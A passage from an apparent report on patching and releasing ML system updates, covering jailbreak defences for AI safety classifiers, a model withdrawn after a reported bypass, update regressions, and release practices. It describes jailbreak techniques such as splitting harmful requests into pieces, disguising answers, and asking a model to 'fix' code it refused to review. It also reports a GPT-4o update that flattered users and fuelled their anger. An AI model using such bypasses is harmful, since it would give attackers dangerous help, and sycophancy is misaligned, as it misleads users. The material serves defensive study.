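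The 93.6% doesn't measure how well the patch would work against a new strategy, because every unseen variant belonged to one of the six strategies the defence had already learned from. Nor did anyone test the patched guard against an attacker who adapted to it. KataGo's patches also stopped the attacks they were built for, but they failed once attackers retrained. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the patching works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

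Relying on fast patching also means assuming that someone will notice a successful jailbreak soon after it happens, and that little harm will occur before the fix. That is a reasonable assumption for the bank, since one missed $30 payment costs it very little, but a poor one when a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

### Making failures rarer

If a single failure could do serious harm, a developer needs filters that can stop most attacks before anyone has reported them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trains filters on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what to allow and what to block. When a new threat appears, developers can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filters. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also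 raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack, found in further testing, that could get past these filters. One splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and the other gets the model to disguise its answer. The first version checked requests and answers with separate filters, so neither could catch an answer that looks harmful only alongside the request. More examples of older attacks would have done little to fix this, so the researchers changed the design to have one filter check the request and answer together.

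The new filter needed 50% more computing than the old pair. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues split the screening into two stages:

1. A probe checks every exchange. It is a very small classifier that reuses numbers the main model has already calculated while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing to run.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier checks the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores, with weights of 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

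The researchers ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, which would have been refused. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than a second, similar classifier's scores were, so combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks.

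The table compares the designs. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Share of traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
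| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the study's own version of the older design. The two intermediate designs refused even less. Anthropic describes the new rate as an 87% drop because it compares it with the 0.38% reported for the first system. The reduction in computing is much larger and clearer than the reduction in refusals.

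The final system also had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but the counts are small. If its true rate were the same as the oldest design's, testers would expect to find 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. Its advantage over the two intermediate designs could easily be due to chance too.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found the one serious weakness after 30 hours, and found no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. The same testing programme had also found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage design without the probe, but experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and a lot of effort. The result for the final system is therefore good evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but much weaker evidence that none exist.

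Even a successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a less capable model. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguises to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance less.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

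In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a commercial model, three days after its launch. The model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so its classifiers sent many requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's launch post said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch for cybersecurity, biology or any other restricted topic. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Selected security organisations received the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

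The dates below come from Anthropic's posts, except for Amazon's call and the approvals on 27 June, which the news site Axios reported.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have bypassed the safeguards |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
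| 27 June | Several agencies have cleared Fable 5, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency have not |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials first spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. The export controls then barred all foreign nationals from using it, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone that evening.

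*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a simple bypass in which Fable 5 refused to review a piece of code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code, which required finding the problems. Accounts differ on how many bypasses there were. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, refers to reports that Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic said it understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

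They also disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws. It adds that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned, but that every other model Anthropic tested could do this too. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and would have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access.

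Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, who need to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris notes that colleagues who shared these concerns hadn't yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the model than of what the bypass could do.

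Anthropic fixed the behaviour, at least in the form Amazon reported, and says its new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) and other later reports repeat the figure, but it comes from Anthropic alone. The company's announcement doesn't include the number of trials or the success rate of new variants. Anthropic also says government testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but this verdict covers both the old and new versions, so it doesn't show how much the patch added.

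A persistent attacker can also get past a 99% block rate. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks, and 100 blocked attempts from one account should be easy to spot.

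Moussouris was right about the burden on defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it doesn't say how many more. The system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic says could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop those requests, the patch does little to keep information about these flaws from an attacker.

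### How much of the delay was technical

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, but this is a poor estimate of how long it takes to patch a jailbreak. Anthropic says it moved quickly to train the classifier but does not say when it started or finished. According to Kahn, it is also unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic about the problem.

The public dates put some limits on how long the repair took. The classifier must have been ready by 30 June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that some agencies had already judged Fable 5 safe to return. If they based that judgment on the new classifier, the repair took at most 15 days from the withdrawal, possibly far less, and the remaining approvals took the next three days. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic took only a day to start restoring access.

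The order of the models' return also suggests that the classifier wasn't the only thing delaying the release. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned first, for a limited group of trusted organisations. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

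Removing the controls seems to have involved more agencies than imposing them. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one. A company planning for a similar incident should estimate repair time and approval time separately, because faster training can shorten only the repair time.

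Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for judging the bypass. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it unlocks, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right, but high on the last, since news reports have described it. The choice of measures matters to Anthropic because its main defence of Fable 5 was that other models could do the same thing.

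### When a patch generalises and when it moves the failure

A patch can block an attack without blocking harmless requests only if its filter can tell them apart. Suppose the filter gives each request a risk score. Scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve, and scores for attacks follow another with the same spread but a higher average. The table shows what happens if the team sets the threshold to block 99% of attacks.

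| Gap between the averages (standard deviations) | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 6 | 0.01% |

Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks, but it always blocks more harmless requests too. Retraining can improve both results by better separating attacks from harmless requests. Guard fine-tuning in *Rapid Response* seems to have improved this separation, since attacks succeeded much less often while refusals barely increased.

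Retraining can't do much to separate attackers from honest users if both send the same requests. The same request to fix a program's flaws may come from its owner or from someone planning to attack it. The filter then needs information from outside the request. Anthropic's trusted-access programmes provide this by checking who the user is, and the bank can similarly check whether a pharmacy payment comes from a device the customer has used before.

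Otherwise, the developer has to decide how many harmless requests to block. Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it blocks on purpose a "safety margin". A jailbreak that unlocks only requests within this margin gives an attacker little, and Anthropic says Amazon's technique is of this kind. A wide margin can therefore make many bypasses harmless, but it also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users, whether or not anyone attacks.

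Over-blocking can need its own patch. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including questions about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the repair, which the company announced on 7 August, about two months after launch. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The company says it still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no figure for how many more it misses.

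A patch is more likely to generalise when it targets something the attacker can't easily change. The text patterns in *Rapid Response* matched the wording of known attacks, so new wording could get around them. Checking requests and answers together blocked an entire method of hiding harmful content, though attackers could still find others. For the bank, a rule about $30 pharmacy payments has the same weakness as the text patterns. A rule about many cards making their first purchase at the same merchant within an hour would be harder to avoid, because the ring needs to use many stolen cards quickly to make money.

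The bank has to measure fraud beyond pharmacies to find out whether the patch has only moved it elsewhere. Suppose the patch stops 500 fraudulent pharmacy payments a day, but over the next week, fraud at pet shops and petrol stations rises by 450 payments a day. A test on pharmacy payments would make the patch look like a complete success, even though total fraud fell by only 50 payments a day. If the patch also blocks 200 honest customers a day, the bank may be better off removing it once a retrained detector is ready.

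## Releasing an update without causing a new failure

A patch or a retrained detector can introduce new errors. Some are side effects of the fix, as when a safety filter starts blocking harmless requests. Others have no obvious link to the problem the team was fixing, and a better average score can hide them.

Suppose the bank runs its old and new detectors on the same 1,000 difficult payments, which investigators have already checked. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%:

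| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 |

The update fixed 50 old errors, which researchers call positive flips, and made 30 new ones on cases the old model got right, which they call negative flips. Accuracy would also have risen to 92% with 20 fixes and no new errors, or with 100 fixes and 80 new errors, so accuracy alone doesn't show how many customers will face a new error. If most of the 30 new errors are on payments to hospitals, the update is a serious failure for hospital patients.

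Papers measure negative flips in different ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of cases, which gives 3% for the bank. Other work divides it by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 3.3%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also calculates what share of the new model's errors are negative flips, which for the bank is 30 of 80, or 37.5%.

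Running both versions on the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. If the two detectors were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 about 3% of the time. If the bank had tested each detector on a different set of 1,000 payments, chance would produce a gap of at least two points about 12% of the time.

### Research on reducing negative flips

One common method is distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old model's outputs as well as to give correct answers. Another is to combine several models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes these methods and two others. One sets a limit on negative flips during training, and the other keeps both the old and new models and chooses between their answers case by case. *RAGFlip* (2026) mentions blending the parameters of the old and new models. It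 also notes that replacing only a system's search component can worsen the answers to some queries, so a team should look for flips even when the main model hasn't changed.

Preserving the answers an old model got right can make the new model worse at new tasks. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) examines classifiers that gain categories with each update. New categories shrink the margins between existing ones, so a small shift in the decision boundary can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Protecting the old categories' margins reduces these errors, but the model may then learn the new categories less well.

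An update can also undo a model's hardening against attacks, as the monthly updates to malware detectors did. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these losses "robustness negative flips."

Negative flips can be common when language models are updated. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each new model failed at least 8% of the problems that the old model had solved.

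Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip. On one set of multiple-choice questions, low confidence in the new model's answer predicted flips well among questions the old model had got right, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. But a deployed system can't identify those questions. On all the questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong. Other signals worked better for programming, but none worked best for every task and update.

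The researchers then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on HumanEval, or about three problems. Going back to the old model repairs some negative flips but also loses some of the new model's improvements. The researchers chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a team choosing them in advance could do worse.

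### The release steps

No method reliably prevents negative flips, so a team has to look for them before and during release. The times below are rough estimates for the bank.

| Step | Failures it catches | Time it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Old failures that return, and correct answers lost on stored cases | Minutes to hours |
| Running the update unseen beside the old model | Crashes, delays and changed decisions on current data | One day to a week |
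| Staged release | Failures that appear only when the update's decisions take effect | About an hour for crashes, days or weeks for small rises in errors |
| Stop conditions | Warning signs that staff might otherwise dismiss | None, if agreed beforehand |
| Rollback | None, but it limits how long a failure lasts | None before release, and minutes to a day after a failure |

**Regression tests** check that an update still does what the old version did. The bank should store past attacks, ordinary payments of every main type, and a short list of cases that no update may get wrong. It should count flips separately for each type of payment. These tests can't catch a failure nobody thought to include.

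**Running the update unseen**, often called shadow deployment, means that both versions score each payment but only the old one's decisions take effect. Each detector either blocks or approves a payment, so when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Investigators can therefore compare the detectors' accuracy by checking only the payments on which they disagree. In the example, that is 80 payments instead of 1,000, or four days' work at 20 a day. However, the bank won't see how thieves or customers respond to the new detector, because the old one is still making the decisions.

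In a **staged release**, developers give the update to a small share of users first and expand it only if checks pass. The first group has to be large enough to reveal the failure. If a fault affects 1 device in 1,000, a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected device. The group should also resemble the whole population, since staff and volunteers may use the product in unusual ways. Small rises in errors take longer to detect than crashes, because investigators need a few hundred labels no matter how many customers have the update.

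**Stop conditions** are limits that the team writes down before release. The bank might stop the release if any server crashes, or if the new detector blocks 20% more payments than the old one in the same hour. Someone on duty needs the authority to stop it without calling a meeting.

**Rollback** restores the previous version. It works only if the team has kept that version, its settings and any data formats it needs, so the team should practise rolling back. Rollback also restores the old version's weaknesses. If the bank rolls back to its January detector, the $30 pharmacy trick will work again unless the bank keeps its rule for those payments separate from the detector.

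### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

In July 2024, an update to Falcon, CrowdStrike's program for detecting attacks on customers' computers, crashed Windows machines around the world. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) puts the total at 8.5 million and lists airlines, banks, media and healthcare among the sectors disrupted. The fault was in ordinary software rather than a machine learning model, but a model update could fail the same way if it skipped the same checks.

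CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program, which include its AI models, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", which contains patterns for spotting suspicious behaviour, was not released in stages because it was meant to keep up with new threats.

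| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases a Falcon version that supports a new type of pattern |
| 5 March | The new type passes a stress test, and the first pattern goes out |
| 8–24 April | Three more patterns go out without problems |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | Two more patterns go out, and machines begin to crash |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws the faulty update |
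| 29 July | About 99% of Windows sensors are online again |

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the definition of the new type listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because the tests and the earlier patterns accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to read it. When one of the July patterns required a specific value for that input, Falcon tried to read an input that didn't exist, and the error crashed the whole operating system.

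CrowdStrike had a program that checked each update before release, but it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs. The 12 automated test cases had the same flaw, so running them more often would not have helped. Trying the actual update on a few real machines would probably have revealed the problem.

If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But CrowdStrike would also have needed the right test for when to stop the release. The company says the number of connected sensors typically varies by about 1% from week to week, so a check on the total could have missed the crashes. Comparing machines with and without the update would have revealed them almost immediately.

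CrowdStrike rolled back the update after only 78 minutes, which protected other machines but couldn't repair those that had already crashed. The company has since added tests for every input and now releases these updates in stages, with a waiting period at each stage. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI's problem was harder to detect because nothing crashed. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. The new version of the model was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, and it could also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

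OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline, except for the date of the company's first statement, which comes from VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| 25 April | The release is complete |
| 27 April | The problem is clear, and late that night OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
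| 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first statement |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a fuller explanation |

OpenAI had run many checks before release, but none measured sycophancy. Its automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company decided to trust the positive results from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

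A longer trial with more users might not have helped, because OpenAI judged the trial partly by how often users gave answers a thumbs-up. It had also begun to use those ratings in training. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they could both make the update sycophantic and raise its score in the trial.

Testing each change separately didn't reveal the problem either. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the part of training that had limited sycophancy. Teams should therefore test the finished update as well as its parts.

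OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first. A stop condition based on expert judgment is harder to define than one based on crashes, but the bank could require a written answer to every objection from an investigator before the release continues.

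### Approval in advance for medical AI

Some teams also need a regulator's permission to release an update. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Manufacturers generally need to submit a new application for significant changes, and an outdated model could stay in use while they wait.

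A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get certain updates approved in advance. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan should contain:

1. **A description of the changes.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, how often it expects to make them, and whether software will make them automatically. Examples include retraining on new patients or supporting another scanner.
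2. **A protocol for making them.** This covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it, release it and inform users. The tests need pass marks set in advance, and the manufacturer must not release a version with an unresolved failure.
3. **An impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

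The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. If a manufacturer compared each update only with the previous version and accepted a drop of up to 2 percentage points, five updates could lose a total of 10 points without failing a test. A comparison with the original would reveal the loss.

A manufacturer still needs a new review for a new intended use and, in most cases, for a change to the condition or patients the device is for. It will probably also need one for a significant change that the plan doesn't list, or for a listed change that it made without following the protocol. Changing the plan itself generally needs review too. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* therefore warns that a plan isn't blanket permission for a model to keep learning on its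 own or for the manufacturer to replace it.

The current, final version of the FDA guidance dates from August 2025 and keeps the same three parts. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan can face legal action.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan. The researchers looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the plans. Some of the missing parts may exist in documents that aren't public.

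Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from CT scans, was updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared its first two versions on the same 300 patients. The second version, which also uses age, sex and a measure of lung capacity, detected the disease in 44.6% of the patients who had it, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%.

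These percentages amount to six more correct answers. The versions disagreed on about ten patients, so the update must have fixed about eight errors and introduced about two new ones. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The study gives good evidence that the update didn't make Fibresolve much worse, but weak evidence of an improvement. The patient records date from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison can't show how either version performs on today's patients.

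Other regulators are adopting similar ideas. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes a provider defines during the first assessment don't trigger a new one, though the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised principles for such plans. The rules are less settled for devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate these devices before approval and monitor them afterwards.

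### Speed against testing

The old model stays in use while an update is tested, and during an attack each day of delay can cost more than a faulty update would. Suppose 2% of the bank's updates contain a serious fault that would cost $500,000 if it reached every customer. If one extra day of staged release catches all these faults, it saves an average of $10,000 per update.

A day of staged release is worthwhile for a routine update. If daily losses grow by $100 each day, keeping a 20-day-old detector for one more day costs about $2,000, less than the roughly $10,000 that the staged release is expected to save. During an attack that costs $20,000 a day, the same delay costs twice what it saves. An hour of staged release costs only about $830 during the attack, so it is worthwhile if it catches at least a tenth of the faults a full day would catch.

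An adaptive opponent strengthens the case for a fast release. While only 1% of customers have a patch, the fraud ring can still attack the other 99%, and it may use the first stage to learn how the patch works. The case for caution is stronger when harm is hard to undo. Restoring last week's model can't reverse a hospital's missed diagnosis, whereas a bank can refund a customer it wrongly blocked.

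Neither CrowdStrike's update nor OpenAI's was an emergency fix, so their failures are not a good argument against acting quickly in an emergency. CrowdStrike released its update "as part of regular operations" to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and OpenAI was trying to improve an already popular product. Both companies could probably have waited a few more days without much harm.

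The CrowdStrike and OpenAI failures show that a team can't skip testing just because a change looks small. CrowdStrike's update contained two new patterns, and OpenAI had expected its own to be "fairly subtle". The bank can release an urgent rule for pharmacy payments after running it for an hour on a small share of cards, as long as it can switch the rule off. The bank can put the retrained detector through the full release process while the rule is in place.

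## Shortening the unreliable period and operating through it

Release checks take up only part of the unreliable period. Suppose the June attack is too varied for a simple rule, so the bank needs a retrained detector, and the whole repair takes 30 days:

| Stage | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that the catch rate has fallen | 4 |
| Diagnosis | Investigators work out which payments the detector misses | 1 |
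| Data collection | They gather and label examples of the new fraud | 4 |
| Training | Engineers retrain the detector | 2 |
| Testing | They compare the new version with the old one | 3 |
| Approval | The bank's risk committee signs it off | 10 |
| Delivery | The new version waits for the next software release | 5 |
| Uptake | The last payment systems switch over | 1 |

If the bank buys computers that train the detector ten times faster, training takes about five hours instead of two days, but the whole repair still takes 28.2 days. Halving the approval time would save five days. In general, if a stage takes a share *p* of the total time and a team makes it *k* times faster, the new total is 1 − *p* + *p*/*k* times the old one. Training takes a fifteenth of the bank's repair time, so even instant training would save only about 7%.

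Some stages can also overlap. The committee could start work when data collection starts, approving a test plan and its pass marks instead of waiting for the test results. Its ten days of work would then run alongside the nine days of data collection, training and testing, and the repair would take 21 days.

Skipping the tests can delay a working fix, because a failed fix sends the bank back to diagnosis. Once the bank has noticed the attack, the remaining stages take 26 days with the tests and 23 without them. If 90% of tested fixes work, the bank needs 1.11 rounds on average, or 29 days. If only 70% of untested fixes work, it needs 1.43 rounds, or 33 days. This assumes that the bank notices a failed fix at once, so the actual delay from skipping the tests could be longer.

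For a product with many users, uptake can be the longest stage. If 36 of the vendor's 40 banks install a fix within a day and the other four take three weeks, the unreliable period lasts three weeks, although most banks are safe much sooner.

### Project AMMO

The US Navy now delivers models to its underwater drones much faster than it used to. The drones scan the seabed with sonar, and a model picks out shapes that could be mines. A model that works over sand may do badly over rock or debris, and opponents can change their mines. In 2022, the Navy began working with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, because of concerns that its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt (Verdict, 2024). This led to Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations).

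Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at the unit, told Bloomberg in 2024 that deploying an updated model used to take six months and now took less than a week. ExecutiveBiz reports the unit's own figure of a 97% reduction in update time during an exercise in autumn 2023. That reduction would cut six months to about five and a half days, which is consistent with Ksiazek's account.

The clearest change was in how updates reach the drones. According to Bloomberg, the Navy used to take a drone out of the ocean to update it, but can now send the new model remotely when the drone surfaces. *Mean time to effect* (2026), by Domino Data Lab, one of the project's suppliers, adds that updates to the recognition software previously depended on the hardware maintenance schedule.

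Other stages changed too. Commander Eli Ford said that teams in the 2023 exercise collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent them back to the operators. The Navy can also monitor its models in the field, which should help it detect failures sooner.

The length of the whole process is less clear. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* reports separately that retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment time from 6 months to 6 days. If deployment followed retraining, the total fell from 18 months to 12 days. Neither the officials nor Domino specifies whether their figures include the time needed to find enough examples of a new mine or to get approval outside an exercise.

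Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, quotes a bolder claim from Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". Robinson's example was hypothetical, and Domino had just won a contract worth up to $99.7 million. The Navy did not immediately comment.

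None of these accounts gives the share of mines that the models found, or how many harmless objects they flagged, before or after an update. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit told Bloomberg that the project had helped halve the time it took to search the seabed, and that missions needed ten fewer sailors and took two fewer days. A model that missed more mines could also produce these savings. AMMO is therefore good evidence that a navy can deliver updates quickly, but it doesn't show how much accuracy each update restores.

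Even an accuracy figure would depend on where the Navy tested. Inside Defense reports that Pentagon evaluators criticised the trials of Knifefish, another mine-hunting drone, for taking place in areas similar to those its developers had used for training. A good score there wouldn't show that the drone could cope with an unfamiliar seabed.

The Navy now wants to measure success by speed more widely. GovCIO's *Navy CTO* reports that the Navy's 2026 AI strategy uses "mean time to effect" as the main measure of performance. According to The Decoder, the clock starts when the Navy captures new data. The measure therefore leaves out any time when an opponent is using a countermeasure that no sensor has recorded. A fast update that doesn't work could also look like a success unless the Navy measures accuracy.

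A January 2026 memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called, goes further. It lists both approvals and testing among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not found in law. Faster approval would help if the delay is mostly paperwork. But as the bank's example shows, cutting tests can lengthen the repair if more fixes fail as a result.

### The race between repair and countermeasure

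Against an adaptive opponent, a successful repair may only last until the next countermeasure. Suppose each update works for *W* days before the opponent defeats it, and the next repair takes *R* days. Over many cycles:

share of time effective = *W* / (*W* + *R*)

| Repair time | Each update works for 42 days | Each update works for 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 19% | 3% |
| 30 days | 58% | 17% |
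| 6 days | 88% | 50% |

The 42 days match Patt's rough estimate for the Excalibur shell, and the repair times of 180 and 6 days resemble those before and after AMMO. Combining these figures is only an illustration, because the accounts of AMMO don't show how long its updates stay effective against an opponent.

The share of time the model is reliable depends only on the ratio of *R* to *W*, so making each update last twice as long helps as much as halving the repair time. If repairs take 180 days and updates last 42, either change raises that share from 19% to 32%. A team that can't speed up approval may do better by making its updates harder to defeat.

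The formula relies on several assumptions:

- **The system either works or is useless.** Suppose instead that a weapon hits 70% of its targets when effective and 20% when defeated. With 42-day updates, its average hit rate is 29% with 180-day repairs and 64% with 6-day repairs. Faster repair still helps, but by a smaller factor.
- **Every repair succeeds.** If half of them fail and each new attempt takes another six days, the average repair takes 12 days, and the 88% falls to 78%.
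- **Work starts only after the system fails.** A team with another tested update ready might need only two days to notice the failure and deliver it. The system would then be effective 95% of the time.
- **The opponent needs the same time to defeat each update.** This is the least realistic assumption if opponents study the updates and reuse what they learn.

KataGo's attackers didn't have to start from scratch after each patch. Suppose the first update stays effective for 42 days and each later one for half as long as the previous one. The fourth then lasts only about five days, so even if a repair takes only six days, the system is effective for less than half of that cycle.

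A team can also replace each version before opponents defeat it. The Pentagon memo calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". If opponents need 42 days to defeat each version and a new one arrives every 30 days, they never catch up, provided each new version makes them start again. If the versions share a weakness, opponents can keep working on it from one version to the next.

The average also leaves out when the system fails. An opponent may keep a countermeasure secret until it will do the most damage. A mine detector that works 88% of the time is of little use to a fleet if it fails during the week of a landing.

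### What to do before the fix is ready

A fallback reduces the damage while a team repairs the model, but it doesn't shorten the unreliable period, because the model is still failing.

| Fallback | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Declining uncertain cases | Prevents errors that the model is unsure about, but not confident ones | Some users get no answer |
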